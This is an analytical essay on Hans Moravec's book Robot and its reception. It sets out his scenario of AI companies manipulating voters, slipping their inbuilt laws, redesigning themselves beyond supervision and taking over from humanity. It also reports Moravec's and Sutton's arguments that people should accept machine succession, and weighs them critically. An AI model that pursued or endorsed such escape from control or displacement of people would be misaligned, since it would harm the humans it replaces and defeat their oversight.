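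Voters would control the companies partly by writing laws into their software. In Moravec's design, powerful reasoning and simulation programs plan a company's actions, but much simpler modules set its goals. Those modules would contain an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. They might contain all of corporate law, with weightings to settle conflicts between rules. A company built this way would have no motive to cheat, but it might interpret a law creatively, so people would need to tune it for a period until it followed the intended meaning. Police clauses would require law-abiding companies to act together against a rogue company, by refusing to trade with it or by using force. Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and require any company that grew too large to split into competitors.

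Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules to deal with machines that had broken the first, and that the whole system looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He thought writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did and would occupy the best minds of the 21st century.

Moravec expects companies to win customers by building ever more accurate models of human psychology and steering people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". This is a further weakness, though he doesn't treat it as one, because the customers are also the voters who decide the taxes and the laws in the software. A company that can change what people want to buy can probably change how they want to vote, and it could do so without any desire to cheat, unless someone had thought to forbid it.

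### Exes

Moravec expects human control to end in space, partly because of the rules that keep Earth safe. High taxes on large or dangerous plants would drive companies to do their research among the asteroids, where a small "seed" colony could build whatever it needed from local materials. The research division would answer to its parent company, but if the parent went bankrupt, the division would carry on with nobody in charge. Moravec described the result to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

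People would join these machines by choice. In the 1993 essay, anyone on Earth may improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wants more, such as a robot body, must give up the legal status of a human being, including the vote, the pension, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In exchange they receive complete freedom and enough money for a homestead in space. Voters might let a person hedge by leaving behind a copy, altered so that it prefers to stay. Moravec calls both the former people and the former companies "Exes".

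The inbuilt laws would stop constraining Exes because Exes redesign themselves and no voters supervise the changes. Neighbours would probably eat any Ex that fell behind, and Moravec compares people who leave Earth late to newly hatched turtles scrambling for the sea under hungry birds. He still expects some decency to survive. An Ex might keep a rarely altered "constitution" of principles while the rest of its design changed constantly. Selection would favour constitutions that made an Ex trustworthy, since immortal beings with enormous memories would remember who had cheated. War would be rare because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces".

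These incentives protect those who have something to trade. The pensioners on Earth would have almost nothing that an Ex wanted, apart from the planet. Moravec suggests widening the police clauses into a planetary defence, but he also expects the frontier to develop faster than Earth's restricted economy, so the defenders would fall further and further behind. Governments could try to prevent this by requiring every space division to shut down when its parent company failed, but they would have to enforce the rule without exception, since one surviving division could start the process. Moravec told Platt that he did not think humanity would last long under these conditions, and that the takeover would be "swift and painless".

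### Should people accept it?

Someone could accept Moravec's predictions and still think the outcome would be a catastrophe. In his synopsis, Moravec predicts that machines could displace people from existence, and adds that people should give them every advantage and be ready "to bow out when we can no longer contribute". The prediction rests on computing power and competition, but the advice needs a separate argument, which is that the machines are our children. In *Robot* (1999), he writes that they would grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values. When Platt called the outcome our demise, Moravec answered that a new generation of children does not mean the extinction of their parents' generation.

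But parents die whether or not they have children, whereas the machines would replace people who could otherwise have gone on living and had human descendants. Moravec also expects the machines to grow less like us. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), he expects minds in the distant future to be as far from human concerns as ours are from those of bacteria. If sharing our values is what makes the machines our heirs, those values have to survive generations of competition in space, and the argument about reputation gives only modest grounds for thinking they will. His other, more practical reason is that biological people will sooner or later face an asteroid, a disease or a change in the sun that they cannot survive. That is a good reason to spread beyond Earth and perhaps to change ourselves, but it does not require anyone to give way to machines.

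Killheffer, in *Books*, his column for *Fantasy & Science Fiction*, asked why we would ever choose such a future. He had cheered for Deep Blue against Kasparov and rationally agreed with Moravec in principle, but he was surprised by his resistance to the book. He wondered whether this was mere nostalgia for a future of moon colonies and starships, but leaned toward thinking that no species should accept extinction without a fight. He suggested that people might decide not to build the robots, or might make sure they never took over. The book's assurance that the machines would preserve us "in some form" did little to comfort him.

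Moravec had told Platt in an interview that people will choose whether to buy a cleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, and then to one that talks and seems to care about them. He thinks they will want each of these. This plausibly explains how people could reach the end without ever choosing it, but it doesn't answer Killheffer's question, because someone who buys a robot to clean the floor has not agreed to be replaced. In the same interview, Moravec said that progress is "inflicted on people", as evolution is, which fits badly with the idea that they are free to refuse.

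### The Age of Mind

In Chapter 6, the Exes first spread outward by physical colonisation, with robots on the frontier turning raw matter into machinery. Exes behind the frontier have neighbours on every side and cannot expand, so they compete by thinking better. Matter then becomes more valuable as part of a computer than as a tool or a building. In his interview with Blair, Moravec compared the two groups to frontiersmen and white-collar workers. The interior gradually becomes what he calls a cyberspace, where nearly all activity is computation, and this region grows outward behind the frontier.

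*Pigs in Cyberspace* estimates how much the region could hold. Moravec allows 10^15 bits for a human brain and a thousand times more for a body and its surroundings, or 10^18 bits for each person. A city of a million people would then need 10^24 bits. The solar system has about 10^56 atoms, and if every hundred atoms stored one bit, it could hold 10^30 such cities, far more than the 10^22 stars he counts in the visible universe. The region would also seem to grow to the minds inside it as they sped up, because a message crossing a fixed distance at the speed of light would take longer by their clocks.

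Uploaded people would do badly there. A mind that needs a simulated body and has to see data as books or treasure chests would be like someone in a diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, it would replace its human parts one at a time until nothing human remained. Uploading is therefore a much less secure escape from displacement than it first seems, at least for anyone who wants to stay recognisably human.

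Moravec offers the consolation that the expanding region would remember whatever it absorbed. In a draft chapter that Blair printed, it absorbs old spacecraft, early Exes and whole alien biospheres, whose inhabitants continue inside it as simulations without noticing. It would also replay human history many times. Since the original happened at most once, Moravec concludes that we are almost certainly living in one of the replays. This follows only if the later minds run many such simulations and the people in them are conscious.

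The chapter also speculates about the machines' technology. According to Case, it includes a hypothetical material a trillion times denser than ordinary matter, whose circuits would switch a million times faster. Moravec's *Image supplement for ROBOT* lists diagrams of computers that use loops in time, including one for solving chess. Case enjoyed these speculations but found it not "entirely clear what all this has to do with robots". The general idea depends little on such devices, but it does require that competition never stops and that thinking always outcompetes other uses of matter. Those are strong assumptions about beings Moravec says we cannot understand.

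### A mind in every rock

The published book keeps the manuscript's Turing-style answers to nine objections to machine thought. The objections include the claims that machines have no souls and that computers cannot have extrasensory perception. Easton says Moravec included the latter only because Turing had. Another objection is that machines can have no inner experience to give their thoughts meaning. Chapter 7, "Mind Fire", discusses this last objection at length and reaches a very strange conclusion.

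The argument starts from the idea that a mind is a pattern of activity, so a computer with the right pattern would be conscious just as a brain is. But a pattern in a computer depends on interpretation, since the same contents of memory can be read as a number, a temperature or a belief. In *Existence as Ascription*, Moravec (1999) tests whether a mind needs an outside reader by imagining a conscious program living in a simulated world inside a computer. Its maker builds a box that translates the computer's activity into conversation, then dies on the way home, and the box is destroyed with him. The computer keeps running. Years later someone rebuilds the box, and the program tells a long story about its life in the meantime. Moravec concludes that it existed all along because it was interpreting itself.

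Moravec then asks which interpretations count. *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), an essay that refers to "this book" and covers the same material as chapter 7, allows every interpretation that is mathematically possible. One such interpretation is a huge table that pairs each state of an object with a moment in some world. Such a table exists for any object and any world, so the jostling atoms of a rock can count as the workings of a complex, self-aware mind. Nobody could find that mind or talk to it, but it would make complete sense to itself. Moravec then argues that even the rock is unnecessary, and ends with a form of Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist whether or not anyone thinks of them. He holds that all possible minds and worlds exist in the same way, and that our world is the one that contains us.

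The philosopher Hilary Putnam had used almost the same reasoning to attack functionalism, the theory that a mind is what a certain program does, whatever hardware runs it. Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, explains the attack with a waterfall. Its states never repeat, so a suitable interpretation can match them to the steps of any program, including one for your next-door neighbour's mind. If running a program is enough for consciousness, the waterfall is conscious. Putnam gave up functionalism because he thought this conclusion absurd, while Moravec accepted the conclusion and remained a functionalist.

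In *Hello, HAL*, a review for *The New York Times*, the philosopher Colin McGinn (1999) enjoyed the book's forecasts as "good knockabout stuff" but thought its discussion of consciousness "bizarre, confused, incomprehensible". He objected to treating consciousness as an abstraction like number, or as an interpretation of brain activity, and thought Moravec had lost track of the difference between virtual and real. Moravec (1999) replied in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"* that McGinn had rejected the first step, that patterns can carry real meaning, and so had trouble with the rest. Much of the letter concerns John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person follows rules to hold a conversation in a language they do not understand. Moravec estimated that the person would have to work for perhaps 50,000 years to produce each second of intelligent conversation, and he placed the understanding in the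 huge quantity of notes instead of the person.

That is a reasonable defence of machine understanding, but it does not support Moravec's claim about rocks. For that claim, he points out that millions of people already explore worlds hidden in the particle motions of a few silicon chips. In a second letter, about Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil (1999), he adds that "counterintuitive implications do not refute an idea". He is right, but the comparison with video games is poor. Engineers design a games console so that a fixed, fairly simple translation turns its states into pictures, and the pictures respond to the player. With the rock, whoever writes the table that translates its states has to put the whole world into that table.

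David Chalmers, a philosopher who also thinks that a computer could be conscious, answered Putnam in the 1990s. He argued that a system runs a program only if it would still have moved to the state the program required had it been in a different state, so matching a list of states after the event is not enough. Chalmers conceded that, for simple programs without input, a device little more complicated than a clock with a dial could meet this condition. He therefore also required separate parts of the system to hold separate parts of the program's state and to affect one another in the right way. A brain or a computer can meet these conditions, but a rock almost certainly does not for anything as complex as a mind.

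Moravec deals with part of this in his essay. He points to textbooks that send the reader to different pages for different answers, and notes that a script could in principle cover every possible input. But such a script has no parts that interact as the parts of a brain do. Moravec would say it doesn't need them, since for him the soul lies in abstract relationships and not in "the mechanics of how they are encoded". Readers who don't share his Platonism can follow Chalmers and accept that robots may have minds without accepting the same of a rock. The book's earlier chapters do not depend on the last one.

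In the last chapter, Moravec accepts that people who run a realistic simulation of someone in agony are not necessarily more wicked than a novelist with an unhappy character, because the suffering exists anyway and they "merely look on". He thinks cruelty to people and robots matters more than cruelty in fiction only because its consequences are more likely to come back to us. On this view, death also matters much less. A mind always continues in some possible world, so we always find ourselves in one where we exist. Physical laws hold steady while we live because that is the simplest way for our minds to continue, and after we die they must continue in some less orderly world. Moravec does not say how to measure simplicity across all possible worlds, and without such a measure there is no reason to expect an orderly future rather than chaos.

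In the Mind Fire, our descendants learn to travel among these worlds deliberately. Moravec imagines a being that adjusts its body to work at a slightly higher speed of light and so finds itself in a universe where light is faster. Its friends would see only a "suicide by tuning knob" and could never learn whether it had arrived or died. He admits that the attempt would probably fail, but expects later minds to find subtler methods.

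Holt asked why anyone should bother to turn the universe into mind if it already is mind. Moravec himself seems to have found this objection compelling. After talking to him at a conference, More (1997) reported in *Re: Platonic materialism*, a message to a transhumanist mailing list, that Moravec now thought both uploading and cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, were pointless. More called the position suicidal and hoped to write a rebuttal when the book appeared.

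## Reviews, influence and standing today

Moravec's list, *Book Reviews of ROBOT*, has 18 entries from the autumn of 1998 to May 2000, in publications ranging from *Nature* and *The New York Times* to science fiction magazines. Most of the reviews were favorable. Reviewers tended to accept the forecast of humanlike robots, or at least not to dispute it. They disagreed about the metaphysics and about whether people should be content to disappear.

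The trade press was enthusiastic. *Publishers Weekly* called the book a "remarkable report" and *Booklist* found it "reasonably argued". *Kirkus Reviews* recommended it especially to people "fearful of unchecked scientific progress", which is odd because the same review says the machines will eventually replace humans entirely and that Moravec sees no problem with this.

In *Redundancy Has Its Virtues*, published in *Wired*, Platt (1998) found Moravec's picture of the next fifty years "head-bending but persuasive". He recalled that some readers had thought *Mind Children* far-fetched or even repugnant, but said its ideas were beginning to seem commonplace, which he took as a measure of Moravec's ability as a futurist. But ideas can become familiar without coming true, and nobody was much closer to uploading a mind in 1998 than in 1988, when *Mind Children* came out.

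The mathematician John Casti went furthest in accepting the forecast of computing power. In *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, Casti (1999) recommended *Robot* to readers of *Nature* along with Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He thought both books rested on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolutionary processes, including the development of computers, speed up as they build on their own results. Casti wrote that all the available evidence supported this law "completely". He noted that the first MIPS had taken ninety years and that adding another now took a day. However, steady doubling would also produce figures like these, because each doubling adds more than the last. Moravec's chart is better evidence of acceleration, because it shows the doubling time itself getting shorter.

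In *We, robots?*, a review for *The Globe and Mail*, the Canadian poet Christopher Dewdney (1999) remembered the Moravec of *Mind Children* as a libertarian and was surprised to find him calling for strong government and heavy taxes on robot companies. Dewdney worried for a while about "Moravec the authoritarian", then decided that the rules were meant to move superintelligences into space, where they could compete freely. He also reported Moravec's prediction that capitalism will end within a century, because companies that pay their owners will lose to companies that don't. The same pressure would give companies a reason to avoid the taxes that pay for everyone's pension.

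The Carnegie Mellon van's drive across the United States in 1995 impressed Dewdney, Killheffer and the *Kirkus* reviewer. It was a real achievement and probably did more than any calculation to make the later forecasts believable, but it also encouraged readers to think that the hard part was over. Holt and Case were more sceptical about the engineering. Easton sided with Moravec but saw an "almost religious" attachment to belief on both sides, with Moravec trusting in his dreams and his opponents in tradition. That description fits Moravec's Mind Fire better than his forecasts, which gave numbers and dates that could turn out to be wrong.

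Even some transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, had doubts about the ending. In *Moravec's "Robot"*, a message to the Extropians mailing list, Burch (1998) recommended the book as a history of its field but had misgivings about the "highly speculative last third". Burch, a director of the Extropy Institute, thought the novelist Greg Egan had handled similar ideas more entertainingly.

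In the *NYPress* article *Download Robot*, Christine Walker (1999) doubted Moravec's assurance that the machines would remember us. She pointed out that people descend from something like an amoeba but feel no urge to replay its life. "I consulted neither amoeba nor chimp in the construction of this article," she wrote, and she expected superior minds to delete us as casually as people empty the trash on a computer. Moravec could answer that a simulated Earth would take up only a tiny fraction of such a mind's capacity, which removes one reason to delete us but doesn't explain why the mind would keep us.

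### Kurzweil's rival book

Kurzweil was an inventor known for a reading machine for the blind and for software that recognises printed text. His book appeared within months of *Robot*, and reviewers often reviewed the two together. McGinn covered three books on machine intelligence and thought Kurzweil's was the best.

Kurzweil expected human-level machines by 2029, while Moravec expected them in about 2040. (Killheffer gives Moravec's date as 2050.) Kurzweil's date was earlier even though his estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times Moravec's. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which comes to 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. But he started from special neural-network hardware, which in 1997 could do about 2 billion such calculations a second for $2,000. If that doubled every year, it would match the brain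 by 2020, after 23 doublings. Moravec started from ordinary computers and usually allowed for slower growth.

Kurzweil and Moravec also disagreed about where the software would come from. Kurzweil expected researchers to scan the brain in ever finer detail and copy its methods, which he thought would take about ten years after the hardware was ready. Moravec wanted to develop the software gradually, through robots that customers would buy at every stage. Killheffer thought Moravec's interest in bodies might be "tunnel vision" after a career in robotics, but he found the series of useful products easier to believe than Kurzweil's plan. The most capable programs have since come from neither brain scans nor household robots.

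Casti's other main contrast was that people in Kurzweil's future add implants to their brains and gradually merge with the machines, so humans don't exactly disappear. In Moravec's, the machines are our heirs. The contrast is useful but a little too neat, because Moravec also lets people upload themselves, which Casti noted is the process Kurzweil emphasises. Kurzweil and Moravec differ mainly in how much of a person they expect to survive uploading. Kurzweil's future citizen, Molly, can still talk to him in 2099 with a small part of her mind, but Moravec thinks competition would eventually strip uploaded people of everything human. If competition is as fierce as Moravec supposes, Kurzweil's merger would also end with machines replacing humans, only more slowly.

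Moravec deals with money better than Kurzweil does. Killheffer complained that Kurzweil barely asks what uploading would cost or who could afford it, whereas *Robot* has a whole chapter on how people without jobs could live.

*Robot* and Kurzweil's 1999 book came out so close together that neither can have had much effect on the other. Any influence Moravec had on Kurzweil's book is more likely to have come from *Mind Children*, which had an earlier version of the chart in *Robot* that followed the growth of computing through relays and vacuum tubes to microchips. Kurzweil's book uses a chart of the same design to argue that this growth did not depend on any single technology. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) draws on Moravec explicitly. In it, Kurzweil goes through Moravec's retina calculation, multiplies by 75,000 as Moravec had in *Scientific American* in 1999, and gets 10^14 instructions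 a second. He then raises the figure a hundredfold to be safe.

The two books, with another by Neil Gershenfeld of MIT, prompted a symposium at Indiana University in March 1999 called "Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?", which drew more than 300 people. According to Gary Chapman's *Los Angeles Times* column *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* (1999), the organiser, Rob Kling, objected that companies decide which machines get built, whatever scientists predict, and that companies wanted machines for narrow tasks. Manufacturers, for example, had a use for robotic arms but hardly any for a general superintelligence.

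This seems unfair to Moravec, whose schedule consists largely of products and the customers who would pay for them. Kling was right that nobody would soon sell a universal robot, but wrong about programs, since general-purpose AI has become extremely valuable to the companies that make it.

### Transhumanists and the simulation argument

Moravec's connection with the transhumanists predates *Robot*. His paper *The Age of Robots* appeared in the proceedings of the first Extropy Institute conference in 1994, edited by Max More, a co-founder of the institute. In April 1997 the Extropians list carried Easton's unused review of the manuscript Bantam had cancelled, so subscribers could read about the book more than a year before its publication. In March 1999 More sent the list a syndicated version of the *Los Angeles Times* column, headlined *When humans are obsolete*. More later included *Pigs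 in Cyberspace* in an anthology of transhumanist writing, although by then he had strongly rejected Moravec's metaphysics.

The companion paper on computer hardware came out in the first volume of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which later became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. This explains why Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, both regulars on the Extropians list, were among those who responded. They were some of Moravec's most careful critics, and they disputed his numbers because they already agreed with him that a machine could have a mind.

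The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most lasting use of Moravec's estimates. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he took Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations a second as the lower bound for human-level intelligence. For the upper bound, he multiplied the number of neurons in the brain by the synapses per neuron and the rate of signals, and got 10^17. If Moore's law held, he expected the fastest computers to pass the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024.

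Bostrom used the same range in his simulation argument of 2003. He supposed that about 100 billion people had ever lived, for an average of 50 years each. That is roughly 10^20 seconds of human experience, so simulating all of it would take about 10^34 operations at Moravec's figure of 10^14 a second. Bostrom thought a computer with the mass of a planet could do 10^42 operations a second, so it could simulate all of human history in a tiny fraction of a second. He cites *Robot* among works that put the necessary technology only a few decades away. He cites *Mind Children* for the 10^14 figure, although that book's own figure was ten times lower.

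Bostrom's conclusion is more careful than Moravec's. Moravec had said that we are almost certainly living in a replay. Bostrom argued that at least one of three things must be true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of those that survive choose to run them, or we almost certainly live in one. The first two possibilities cover the cases that Moravec's version leaves out. A larger estimate of the brain's computing power would make little difference, because even at 10^17 operations per second for each brain, the planet-sized computer would have more than enough power to run the simulations.

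Bostrom did not share Moravec's attitude to being replaced. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, so people have no reason to assume that their successors would care about anything humans value.

### A warning and a nightmare

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read *Robot* as a warning. In his *Wired* cover story, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he describes being troubled by a passage about dependence on machines in an early copy of part of Kurzweil's book. He then learned that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written the passage. Kaczynski predicted that people might come to depend on machines so completely that switching them off would be suicidal, or else that a small elite would keep control and perhaps look after everyone else like domestic animals. Joy came across *Robot* at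 about the same time and thought it "surprisingly supportive" of this argument.

Joy quoted a passage from *Robot* that he called "a textbook dystopia". In it, Moravec says that when a land bridge joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north wiped out almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years. He argues that robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving prices so high that humans could no longer afford to live.

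The biology is oversimplified, since opossums crossed the land bridge the other way and still thrive in North America. But the economics is sound as far as it goes. The theory of comparative advantage implies that people might always have something to sell to the robots, though nothing guarantees that the price would cover food and housing. Moravec's remedy is taxation, and Joy quotes him saying that it could keep people "in high style", perhaps for a long while, so Joy understood the plan. The two men largely agreed about what could happen, and the comfortable retirement Moravec describes is not so different from Kaczynski's picture of people kept as domestic animals.

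Joy was more interested in things that copy themselves than in superior competitors. He feared that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines would let a small group, or one person, do enormous damage with knowledge alone. He proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous work. Moravec's argument is a reason to doubt that they would, because each step toward the outcome is a product people want. When Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that we would get used to them.

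The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles objected to the more basic idea that a mind could leave its body at all. She was responding to the robot surgeon scene in *Mind Children* rather than to *Robot*, which came out only shortly before her own book, *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She called the scene "a roboticist's dream that struck me as a nightmare" (quoted in *Self and Skin*), and it prompted the research for her book. *How We Became Posthuman* traces the idea to the 1940s, when Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener defined information separately from whatever carries it. Their definition made it easy to picture information as a fluid that can pour between containers without loss.

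Hayles calls the surgery the "Moravec test" and treats it as the successor to the Turing test. Turing wanted to show that machines can think, and Moravec wanted to show that a machine can become a particular person. Hayles compares Turing's test to a magic trick in which the audience accepts the important assumption before the trick seems to begin. The comparison suits Moravec's test even better, because anyone who grants that the program preserves everything that matters about a layer of brain has already granted most of the conclusion. In a later essay, *Wrestling with Transhumanism*, Hayles still calls uploading a "fantasy", though she compares transhumanism to a neurotic lover she keeps failing to leave.

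Hayles is right that Shannon's definition of information, which he made for a specific purpose, cannot show that a person is a pattern, but it cannot show the opposite either. Human thought's dependence on a body does not rule out a substitute body. Moravec gave the body more importance than her criticism suggests. He spent his career arguing that intelligence grows out of seeing and moving, and he gave the patient in his uploading scenario a new body. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* he even accepted that a mind which gave up its sense of having a body would soon stop being human. Hayles regards that change as a loss, while Moravec regarded it as a sacrifice needed to stay competitive.

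### Succession

People today mention Moravec most often for his paradox, which comes from *Mind Children*. Researchers who estimate the brain's computing power, such as Carlsmith, still discuss the retina calculation. Writers on AI and religion draw on both books. Thelot's essay for the Social Science Research Council, *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), cites them through the religion scholar Robert Geraci. It places Moravec with Kurzweil in a tradition of apocalyptic stories in which a prophet condemns a fallen world, a time of suffering follows, and the survivors enter paradise. Thelot concludes that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

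*Robot* does not fit this pattern very well. Moravec puts paradise first, as a long paid retirement, and expects the end to come later, without much pain. Even when a forecast does fit the pattern, that tells us little about whether it is true. Thelot's other question, who gets to be saved, is a better one. Moravec answers it by proposing pensions and homesteads for everyone, but he relies on voters to keep that promise.

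The book matters most now in a dispute about whether AI should succeed humanity. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, quoted *Robot* in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*. He cited its passages on machines displacing humans and on our duty to bow out, and argued that people should prepare for succession instead of fearing it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said succession was inevitable. He argued that humanity has no single authority that could decide against it, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time.

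The last step is close to Moravec's argument about the marsupials, and the first explains why nobody would stop the process. Both are open to question. Governments have sometimes agreed to limit a technology without any world authority, and intelligent people often work for less intelligent ones. Even if every step holds, they show only that succession will happen, not that anyone should welcome it. Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to see the machines as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. If people can choose, his argument gives those who are horrified no reason to change their minds.

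Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the history of ideas about human extinction, counts Moravec among the early "pro-extinctionists". The label fits Moravec's advice that humans bow out better than it fits his predictions, because a person can expect humans to be replaced without recommending it. Moravec would say that nothing important goes extinct if the machines carry on our culture. Language models have made that claim more plausible in one respect, because they learned from human writing and so descend from human culture more literally than any robot in his book. But his case for bowing out depends on machines valuing what people value, and a machine can learn what those values are without adopting them.
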